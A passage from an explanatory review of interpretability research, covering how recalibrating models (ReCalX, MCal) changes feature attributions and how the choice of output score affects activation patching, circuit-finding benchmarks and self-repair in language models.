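(1/d)·‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2·CE_max + √(8·log(1/δ))

The left side is the mean squared difference between the two sets of attributions, and CE_max is the largest calibration error under any set of removals.

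At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and the last term is about 4.9. But a Shapley value based on probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and the mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. The bound in the paper's main text therefore seems to guarantee nothing for Shapley values at this confidence level. It allows a difference of 4.9 even when CE_max is zero and the two explanations should be identical. It falls below 4 only for confidence levels under about 86%. (Decker and colleagues also mention a more general version in their appendix. The arithmetic here concerns the main-text version.)

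A bound on the average error is more useful. Let φ* be the explanation computed after replacing each output with the true class frequencies among inputs that receive that output. Pinsker's inequality limits the squared gap between two probabilities to half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the squared error of each output, averaged over inputs, is at most CE_max/2. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, and (a − b)² is at most 2a² + 2b². The mean squared difference between the Shapley values and φ*, averaged over inputs, is therefore at most 2·CE_max.

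That is the first term of the published bound. The second matches the deviation that Hoeffding's inequality allows for a single draw of a quantity between 0 and 4, and it is large because a single photograph allows no averaging. The theory therefore supports recalibration as a way to limit the typical error over many explanations, but it guarantees almost nothing about any particular one.

### Calibrating before explaining

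*Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022), which predates these theorems, studied image classifiers and recommended calibrating a network before interpreting it. The researchers calibrated only on intact images.

In *Investigating the Impact of Calibration on the Quality of Explanations*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) calibrated random forests and boosted trees on 25 tabular datasets before applying LIME. They found that better-calibrated models had better-calibrated explanations, meaning that the probability implied by LIME's additive model came closer to the observed frequencies. This is expected, because LIME was approximating better probabilities. It doesn't establish that the feature weights were better.

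The same group then built calibration into an explanation method, *Calibrated Explanations* (2024). The weight of a feature is the calibrated probability for the original input minus the average calibrated probability when the feature takes other values. The calibration step, called Venn–Abers, fits two step functions to held-out examples, one assuming that the new case belongs to the class and the other assuming that it doesn't. This gives a range of probabilities, so each feature weight also has a range. A wide range indicates that there is too little data to estimate the weight precisely. LIME and standard Shapley values don't indicate this.

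However, calibrating with a step function can hide a feature's effect. If changing the feature moves the model's score but not past the edge of a step, the calibrated probability stays the same and the feature gets no credit. Correcting miscalibration this way can therefore introduce a small amount of saturation.

### One temperature for each level of damage

Decker and colleagues wanted a model that is calibrated on the damaged inputs themselves, without changing its answers. Their method, *ReCalX*, works as follows:

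1. Divide the possible shares of missing features into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. For each range, remove random sets of features of that size from labelled validation examples.
3. Find the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss on these damaged examples, using their real labels.
4. When computing an explanation, divide the logits for each damaged input by the temperature for its range.

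They used 200 validation examples per dataset and ten damaged copies of each example in every range, then measured calibration on at least 5,000 other examples. The table shows the largest calibration error across all ranges for four ImageNet classifiers and two kinds of damage. SigLIP is a model that compares images with text descriptions of the classes.

| Classifier and damage | Original | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
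|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, black pixels | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121, black pixels | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer, black pixels | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP, black pixels | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50, blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet-121, blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Vision transformer, blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP, blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

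A two-class model that is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.31 if its confidence is 0.9, and 0.008 if its confidence is 0.66.

Temperature scaling, which fits one temperature to intact images, worsened the vision transformer's calibration under both kinds of damage. This is probably because a temperature chosen to make predictions on intact images more confident does the same for damaged images, where the model is already overconfident. Temperature scaling also worsened calibration in seven of eight tests on tabular data, where average values replaced the missing features. In the worst case, a network tested on the Pol dataset, it raised the maximum error from 0.863 to 1.017, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.091. ReCalX lowered the maximum error in all sixteen tests, though by only 7% for a residual network on credit data.

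A single temperature can't correct calibration at every level of feature removal because the error varies with how many features are missing. In most of the models, the error grows as more features are removed, but the ResNet-50 with black pixels is worst calibrated when few are missing.

With the vision transformer's figures for black pixels, the average version of the bound limits the typical (root mean square) error of a Shapley value to 0.72 before recalibration and 0.12 after. Even 0.12 is a loose limit, because an image has many patches and their values can't sum to more than one. The true limits could also be higher, because the measured maximum is over levels of damage rather than every possible set of patches, and pooling many sets can cancel errors in opposite directions.

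### Do the explanations improve?

Decker and colleagues first tested how much very small changes to the input alter the explanations. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and single removals to 200 ImageNet photographs, using all four classifiers and both kinds of damage. ReCalX lowered the average sensitivity in all 24 combinations, by between 3% and 23%. For LIME on the vision transformer with black pixels, the average fell from 1.498 to 1.155. The maximum sensitivity also fell, although in one case only from 0.777 to 0.776. Lower sensitivity is desirable, but it doesn't show that the explanations became more accurate, because even a blank map would be perfectly stable.

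The second test ranked features by their average Shapley values over 1,000 examples, removed the top three, and retrained the model. On a dataset about electricity prices, the loss rose by 33% with the ranking from the recalibrated model and by 24% with the original ranking. Wherever the two rankings differed on the four main tabular datasets, the recalibrated one raised the loss more. The paper reports similar results on six more datasets and for LIME.

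An earlier, shorter paper by Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, compared the maps with the parts of each photograph that people consider important. For Shapley values, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for a DenseNet, from 0.126 to 0.172 for a vision transformer and from 0.196 to 0.221 for SigLIP. For LIME, it rose by less than 0.02. The share of positive importance inside a box around the object rose by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The gains are consistent, but most are small, and the correlations remain low.

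All of these results compare ReCalX with the original probabilities. A comparison with log-odds would be just as informative, because log-odds also reduce the effects of saturation and need no validation data. But log-odds wouldn't correct a model that stays too confident on damaged inputs, so the comparison would help separate the benefit of better calibration from the benefit of reduced saturation.

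### Does recalibration change what we are explaining?

Someone who asks why a model assigns 99.75% confidence to a prediction may reasonably object to an explanation of a different model that assigns only 95%. If the original model is overconfident, an explanation that hides this is less faithful to it.

Decker and colleagues anticipated this and allow only *information-preserving* recalibration, which leaves the mutual information between the output and the label unchanged for every set of features. Temperature scaling qualifies because anyone who knows the temperature can reverse it. It also keeps the classes ranked in the same order of probability for each input.

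This is a good reply to the objection that ReCalX creates new decisions, but a less convincing defence of the explanation. The explanation compares the probability of one class across different inputs, not the probabilities of different classes within one input. Recalibration can change the order of the inputs by that probability, as it did for the cat's ears and tail.

ReCalX can even give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose we add a third feature, N, to the two-feature model, and N has no effect on the log-odds. Suppose also that the fitted temperatures are 1 for the full input, 2 with one feature missing and 3 with two missing. Removing N from the full input doesn't change the log-odds but raises the temperature, so the probability falls. The Shapley values are 0.298 for A, 0.158 for B and 0.042 for N. If every input used the same temperature, N would get exactly zero.

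We also can't defend the 0.042 as a fact about the data, because N may be pure noise. It arises because all sets of the same size share one temperature, whether the missing feature is essential or irrelevant. Fitting a separate temperature for each set would solve this, but there are far too many sets. With dozens of features, each one's share of this effect should be small and roughly similar, so I expect it to matter more for deciding whether a feature has any influence than for ranking the top few.

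For the same reason, ReCalX can't fix the explanation for the question about where the Broncos practised. Deleting "Broncos" and deleting "the" both remove one word, so both get the same temperature.

### A repair that changes the answers

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, go further by letting the repair change the model's predictions on damaged inputs. In one example, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. Temperature scaling cannot reverse that switch. Their method, *MCal*, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and the vector b can favour some classes over others. As in ReCalX, they recommend fitting W and b separately for each level of damage.

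MCal is fitted to the answers that the same model gives to intact inputs, not to real labels. Its probabilities therefore estimate how likely the model is to give each answer once it has the whole scan. This keeps MCal closer to the model than ReCalX in one respect, because if the model is wrong about the intact scan, MCal learns to predict that wrong answer, but it also takes MCal further away by overriding the model's output for the damaged scan. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and checked that accuracy didn't fall at any level of damage.

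Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. Their measure of bias compares how often the model predicts each class on intact and damaged inputs. On one of the tabular datasets, it was 0.102 both before any correction and after temperature scaling, but 0.00002 after MCal. The measure depends only on which class scores highest, which temperature scaling doesn't change. More surprisingly, MCal also often beat retraining the whole model. They suspect this is because they fitted a separate correction for each level of damage. A single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining.

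MCal also improved LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans on a test of whether the top-ranked features alone preserve the model's confidence. But MCal is fitted to recover the model's original answer from incomplete scans, so it should improve this score even if the ranking of the features stays the same.

### True to the model or true to the data?

A similar disagreement arose earlier over how to fill in missing features. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and income is correlated with postcode. If we replace the postcode with a random one and leave the income alone, the output doesn't change, so postcode gets no importance. If we instead average over incomes that are typical for the postcode, knowing the postcode changes the expected output, so postcode gets some importance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, described the first approach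 as true to the model and the second as true to the data, and argued that the right choice depends on the application. In their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery, different approaches worked better.

The distinction between being true to the model and true to the data also helps with calibration, but how to fill in removed features and whether to recalibrate are separate choices. A researcher can fill in features in the way that is true to the model and still recalibrate the output. ReCalX moves explanations towards the data because it fits its temperatures to real labels. The best evidence for ReCalX comes from removing features and retraining, which mostly measures what information the data contains. The rise of 33% instead of 24% therefore suggests that recalibrated explanations are better at finding informative features, but it doesn't show that they describe the original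 network better.

Which output to explain depends on how people use the model. If a bank automatically rejects applicants when the raw probability of default exceeds 0.2, an applicant needs to know what moved the raw probability, however badly calibrated it is. A biologist who uses a model to find out which genes predict a disease would be better off explaining calibrated probabilities, since the model's overconfidence is of no biological interest. An engineer looking for faults should start with the original outputs. If real brain scans sometimes have large black areas, the engineer needs to know that these areas switch the model's prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", and MCal would hide the switch.

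People often use only the model's top answer. The objection to recalibration is then much weaker, because the original probabilities affected the outcome no more than the recalibrated ones do. Calibrated probabilities at least have a clear meaning, since a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 means the answer is right less often.

ReCalX works on logits that the explanation method has already computed, so a user can produce explanations with and without recalibration from the same model runs. Testing whether an explanation inherits flaws from poor calibration therefore takes little extra compute.

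## How does the choice of output change what ablation and patching find in language models?

When researchers change activations inside a model to find out which of its parts produce an answer, they also have to choose an output score. In language models, this choice can affect which component looks most important and whether a harmful one is detected.

### Three runs of one model

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

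1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved value from the clean run.

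If the model now answers "Paris", the component carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest, usually *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, or *MLPs*, which process each position separately. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching won't reveal the parts of the model that handle English grammar or recognize that the sentence needs a location. Another method corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's name, which gives the model an off-distribution input.

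The effect of a patch is the change in the output score between the corrupted run and the patched run. These are the usual scores:

- The probability of "Paris", or its logarithm.
- The logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda divide its change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean run's probabilities for all tokens and the patched run's. A helpful patch lowers it.
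- Accuracy, or the rank of "Paris" among all tokens.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The table shows this for a model that chooses only between "Paris" and "Rome".

| Probability of "Paris" before | After | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference | New top answer? |
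|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 0.0117 | 0.010 | 1.99 | 2 | No |
| 0.135 | 0.536 | 0.401 | 1.38 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 2 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.9986 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2 | No |

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the logit difference the most natural unit for these models. Each component adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, and the logit difference is a roughly linear function of that total. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name therefore gets the same credit whatever the other components do. (This is only approximate, because the model rescales the total before computing the logits, and some components respond to what others have written.)

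They also plotted several scores for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with an Eiffel Tower prompt. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, but its probability jumped around layer 17. The logit difference rose only modestly around layer 17, and the answer's log-probability was nearly flat after that. Someone looking for the decisive layer could name layer 15 or layer 17, depending on the score.

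### Where does the model look up a fact?

According to a well-known hypothesis, language models retrieve a fact while processing the last token of its subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested how much the evidence for this depends on the output score. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL, at each position in the text. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

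| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped it for a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped subjects, the last token matters much more than the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only slightly more by logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens matter more than the last token by logit difference.

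The softmax probably explains much of this gap. In the corrupted run "Paris" is unlikely, and from a low starting point the probability grows almost exponentially with the logit. If the probability starts at 0.01, a patch that adds 4 to the log-odds raises it by 0.345, while a patch that adds 2 raises it by only 0.059, a ratio of 5.8:1 instead of 2:1. Removing features from a confident input had the same effect in the two-feature model, where the weaker feature's measured effect almost disappeared. The order can flip when we add up the effects of patches measured separately. One patch that adds 4 has a larger effect on probability than three patches that add 2 each (0.345 against a total of 0.178), but a smaller effect on logit difference (4 against 6).

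Both ratios describe GPT-2 XL correctly. The probability shows which restored activations bring the model close to saying "Paris". It is good evidence that the last subject token matters for that, but weak evidence that the middle tokens contribute little. A more basic reason for caution is that the model answered only 49% of these prompts correctly, so the averages probably include many facts it doesn't know.

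### A harmful head that probability fails to detect

Zhang and Nanda's other main example is *indirect object identification*. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 small does this and found two heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10, that noticeably hurt its performance by lowering the logit of the right name. They called these heads *negative name movers*.

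Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then patched each head, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and counted the head as detected if that average was at least two standard deviations from the mean for all heads. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both harmful heads, but probability detected only one of them, head 10.7.

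The reason is simple arithmetic. In the corrupted run, the average probability of "Mary" is 0.03. It can't fall below zero, so no head can have an effect below −0.03. The mean effect is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.015, which puts the threshold for a harmful head at

0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

To cross the threshold, a head would have to lower the probability from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10 has an effect of −0.022, which lowers the probability to about 0.008. That is a reduction of nearly three quarters, but the head still doesn't count as important. A helpful head, by contrast, could in principle raise the probability by 0.97. Large positive effects also increase the standard deviation, which makes the threshold harder for harmful heads to reach.

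A looser threshold would have caught this head, which is 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, but it wouldn't help in a second experiment, where Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob […], Carol". The probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was then only 0.0005, so no head could lower it by more than that. Using probability as the metric, they detected neither harmful head, though they still detected them using logit difference. When they instead added noise to the second "John", the probability was 0.13, high enough for both heads to lower it detectably.

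KL divergence avoids the floor because it depends on log-probabilities, which can keep falling. A drop from 0.03 to 0.008 changes the probability by only 0.022 but lowers its natural logarithm by 1.3. Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, would replace the floor with a ceiling. Removing a harmful head's contribution should make "Mary" more likely, but the probability can't rise much if it is already close to 1.

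Changing the corruption method also changed the results. With noise, head 0.10 appeared harmful under both probability and KL divergence, although earlier work had found that it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts how this head works. A better output score would therefore not have made the experiment reliable.

### When logit difference rewards damage

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because it ignores components with more general effects. A head that raises the logits of all names makes "Mary" more likely but does not affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference the most, but their comparison with the alternatives finds a flaw that the others mostly lack.

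| Score | Continuous? | Linear in the model's confidence? | Measures Mary against John, whatever the chance of a name? | Can improve when a patch breaks the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit | Yes | Usually | Yes | Perhaps |
| Log-probability | Yes | Not near p = 1 | No | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accuracy or rank | No | No | No | No |

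The "yes" for the plain logit in the fourth column seems too generous. A head that raises the logits of all names also raises the logit of "Mary", and Heimersheim and Nanda say a logit can pick up components that contribute to many logits at once.

The flaw in the last column arises because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that wrecks the model, so that it gives every token the same logit, brings the difference to 0. The normalized effect is then

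(0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.5

By this measure, a patch that destroys the model gets 0.5, the same score as one that restores half of its performance. A patch that halves all the logits gets 0.25, although it adds no information about the Eiffel Tower. The probability of "Paris" would show that the model had been destroyed, since it would be about 0.00002 with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately, to see whether the right answer gained or the wrong one lost.

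A rise in log-probability is ambiguous too, because suppressing the other answers may be a different mechanism from promoting the right one. Accuracy has a threshold, so a component that contributes a lot can get no credit, while another gets all of it for adding the last small amount needed to cross the threshold. Once the model has run, calculating several scores takes little extra compute, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at all of them. They expect the choice of score to matter less when a researcher is confirming a complete circuit than when finding its parts one at a time.

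### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

Some components have large effects on the loss and almost none on the order in which the model ranks tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied one such group, *entropy neurons*, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These neurons sit in the last layer, just before the model rescales its residual stream to a standard size (*layer normalization*) and computes the logits. Their output is large but points in directions that the final weight matrix maps to almost zero, so it hardly affects any logit directly. But it makes the residual stream larger, so the normalization divides the whole stream by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

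This is much like raising the temperature. If such a neuron halved the logits of the first cat photograph, different scores would give very different accounts of it:

| Score | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | Cat | Cat |
| Logit difference, cat over dog | 3 | 1.5 |
| Loss if the animal is a cat | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Loss if the animal is a fox | 4.07 | 2.31 |

The neuron has no effect on accuracy, but it slightly raises the loss when the model is right and greatly lowers it when the model is wrong. If 12% of such photographs showed foxes and the rest cats, its average effect on the loss would be about zero. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss.

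To test the mechanism, they fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 small at their average activation and measured the change in loss, once with the normalization free to adjust and once with its scale frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements barely differed. For six entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers also found entropy neurons in other model families, up to LLaMA2 7B. Methods that calculate a component's contribution to each logit by multiplying its output by the final weight matrix leave out the normalization, so they would largely miss these neurons.

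One of the strongest examples is neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small, which makes the model less certain of its predictions. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, so that it could predict the second copy with high confidence. When they limited the neuron's activation during the second copy to its average from the first, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

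A logit difference doesn't filter out entropy neurons. It shrinks towards zero when they are active, so an entropy neuron looks harmful in a run where the right answer leads and helpful in a run where the wrong answer leads. The second case is a milder version of the problem with the wrecked model that scores 0.5. A high score for an entropy neuron would mislead someone who wants to know how the model chose "Mary" over "John", but not someone who wants to know why the model is only 74% sure.

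The same paper also introduces *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. This moves the model's predictions towards or away from word frequencies. Such a neuron affects the logit difference between a common name and a rare one, even though it has nothing to do with who received the book. Using each name equally often as the right and the wrong answer should cancel most of this effect.

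### A benchmark for circuits

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carries out a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

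Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share and sets everything else to the values it would have on a counterfactual prompt. It then measures the *faithfulness* of the circuit C relative to the full network N:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answers to the original and counterfactual prompts, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component replaced. The benchmark repeats this for ten circuit sizes k, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and combines the results into two scores:

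CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) rewards circuits that do well on the task, so higher is better. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so zero is best. Mueller and colleagues introduced both because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for either goal.

A circuit can exceed 1 if it leaves out harmful components. Suppose the helpful components add 6 to the logit difference, the harmful ones subtract 2, and the empty circuit has a difference of 0:

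| Circuit | Logit difference | f | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All helpful components, no harmful ones | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Two thirds of the helpful contribution, no harmful components | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful components only | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The circuit in the third row looks perfect, although it is missing a third of what helps and everything that hurts. Heimersheim and Nanda had already described this problem as unsolved. KL divergence is a partial remedy because it penalizes any deviation from the full model's probabilities, but it is also affected by changes unrelated to the task. CMD averages faithfulness over prompts before measuring its distance from 1, so a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can get a good CMD. KL divergence avoids this because its values are never negative and so can't cancel.

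Overshooting is common in the benchmark's results. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, averaging them over several points between the two inputs, much as integrated gradients does. On indirect object identification, its CPR was 1.85 for GPT-2 small, 2.08 for Llama and 3.20 for Gemma-2 2B. Since f returns to 1 for the full model, a CPR of 3.20 would require f to be about 3.9 if it were constant for all circuits with up to half of the connections. Leaving out components like entropy neurons, which shrink every logit, may explain some of the overshoot. By contrast, a method that learns its circuit by minimizing KL divergence had a CPR of 0.97 for GPT-2 small and 0.98 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. By CMD, it tied with the gradient method on GPT-2 small (0.03 for both) and was almost as good on Qwen.

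The two scores can even reverse a ranking. These are the results for Llama on the questions about colours:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, averaged gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Connections, averaged gradients | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Connections, single gradient | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Random ranking | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The method with the best CPR has more than three times the CMD of the method in the third row. This is partly because the benchmark builds different circuits for the two metrics. For CPR it keeps the connections with the highest scores, while for CMD it keeps those with the largest absolute scores, including strongly harmful ones.

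*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components. The last row of the worked example shows how this can happen. If the harmful components have the largest individual effects, they are added first, and the smallest circuits then behave even less like the model than an empty circuit does. The objection is fair if CMD is supposed to measure whether a method found the right components, but it is less convincing if CMD measures whether a small circuit can stand in for the model, because these small circuits can't.

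### Which scores do recent studies use?

The benchmark has made logit difference a common choice of output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the benchmark's CMD score to evaluate a new attribution method on Llama 3.1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which three teams submitted circuits to the benchmark. Different teams had the strongest results on its two scores, CPR and CMD. An average of four existing methods did best on CPR. The team with the best CMD results noticed that a connection's estimated effect can be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. It filtered out these unstable connections, filled part of the circuit with the most helpful of those left, and chose the rest by the size of their estimated effect alone.

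*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns an importance score for each component by repeatedly keeping a random number of the top-ranked components, replacing the others with counterfactual values, and adjusting the ranking to increase the logit difference. It therefore trains on the quantity that CPR measures. By the same calculation as before, a CPR of 5.6 implies circuits with a faithfulness of about 7. Such circuits are good evidence about which components favour the right answer, but a poor description of how strongly the full model prefers it.

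Arora and colleagues criticize CPR on similar grounds. Because logit differences have no upper limit, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide failure at others. Large circuits also dominate the score, and a random ranking of connections gets about 0.25 because f rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the connections to all of them. They propose *compactness*, which measures how often a circuit gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one and gives much more weight to small circuits.

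Changing the score changes the conclusions. Their method has the best CPR for every type of component they tested, but its compactness is sometimes slightly worse than that of integrated gradients, unless they train it with more emphasis on small circuits. Two older methods that learn a circuit of one fixed size do well on CPR but have lower compactness than simply multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. However, compactness again relies on a threshold, so a circuit with seven times the model's logit difference gets the same full score as one that rates the right answer barely above the wrong one.

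Some researchers use several scores or compare the whole output. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, reported both logits and probabilities in a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions. Logits can reveal components that demote an answer, which are hard to distinguish using probabilities because the softmax brings every unlikely token close to zero. Probabilities make it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales, and to separate a change in one answer from a change in the whole vocabulary. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the part of a model that best approximates its full output. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct the most probable tokens. A logit difference between two answers couldn't show this, because it leaves out the other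 tokens.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), measure effects on logits. To build a graph, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and trace the steps that lead to an output on one prompt. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each feature and input token on each output logit in the graph. An effect on one logit can include a shift common to all tokens' logits, which changes no probability. But the graph gives separate effects for each output token, so a user can examine why the model preferred "Paris" to "Rome" by subtracting the effects on the "Rome" logit from those on the "Paris" logit, if both tokens are in the graph.

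## Can removal understate a component even when the output is well chosen?

A logit difference can reveal a component that a probability misses, but only if removing the component changes the logits. Sometimes the logits hardly change because the rest of the network compensates, which is called *self-repair*. When self-repair is complete, the probability, the logit difference and the loss all stay the same, so switching from one to another doesn't reveal the component.

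### How much do models compensate?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start from a component's *direct effect*, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token if nothing downstream responds. They then ablate the component, let the rest of the model respond, and compute

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Without self-repair, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Each logit is measured relative to the average logit, so a shift shared by all tokens doesn't count.

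Researchers ran Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data and replaced the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text. Many heads in the later layers of this and other models showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the logit even rose after they removed a head that had been pushing it up.

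In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues had earlier removed whole attention layers from a model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When one layer was removed, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. In the middle layers, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that contributes 1 to the logit appears to contribute 0.3. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without *dropout*, a technique that switches off random units during training and that some researchers had blamed for the effect.

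### Where does the compensation come from?

One source is the normalization before the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization divides it by a smaller number (S′ instead of S) and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale makes the head's contribution look over a third smaller than it is. As with entropy neurons, measuring a logit difference doesn't avoid this.

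Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough, because the raw shares varied so widely across tokens that Rushing and Nanda limited each one to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They also note that 30% could partly mean that normalization overcompensates on 30% of tokens.

Another source is a small set of neurons in later MLPs that normally subtract part of what a head writes, and subtract less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

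Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested GPT-2 XL on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". When they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs, 0.32 from heads that suppressed the answer less than before, and about 0.14 from normalization.

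They also found that compensation depends on model size. When they removed heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits from each model, the logit difference ended up 0.05 above its original value in Pythia-410M but fell by 0.38 in Pythia-12B. Someone comparing these two ablations could conclude that the heads matter only in the larger model, even though their direct contributions were equal. This is one task, so it doesn't show that ablation is generally safer in larger models.

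### Erasure or backup?

The same amount of self-repair can arise in two quite different ways, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with toy models. In *erasure*, a later component was already cancelling part of the head's output. In *backup*, a later component does nothing until the head is gone. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.3:

| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
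| Head's direct effect | 1 | 1 |
| Later component, head present | −0.7 | 0 |
| Logit, head present | 0.3 | 1 |
| Later component, head removed | 0 | 0.7 |
| Logit, head removed | 0 | 0.7 |

Self-repair is 0.7 in both columns. With erasure, I think 0.3 fairly describes what the head achieves in the intact model, and the direct effect overstates it. With backup, the head supplies the whole logit, so removal understates its contribution.

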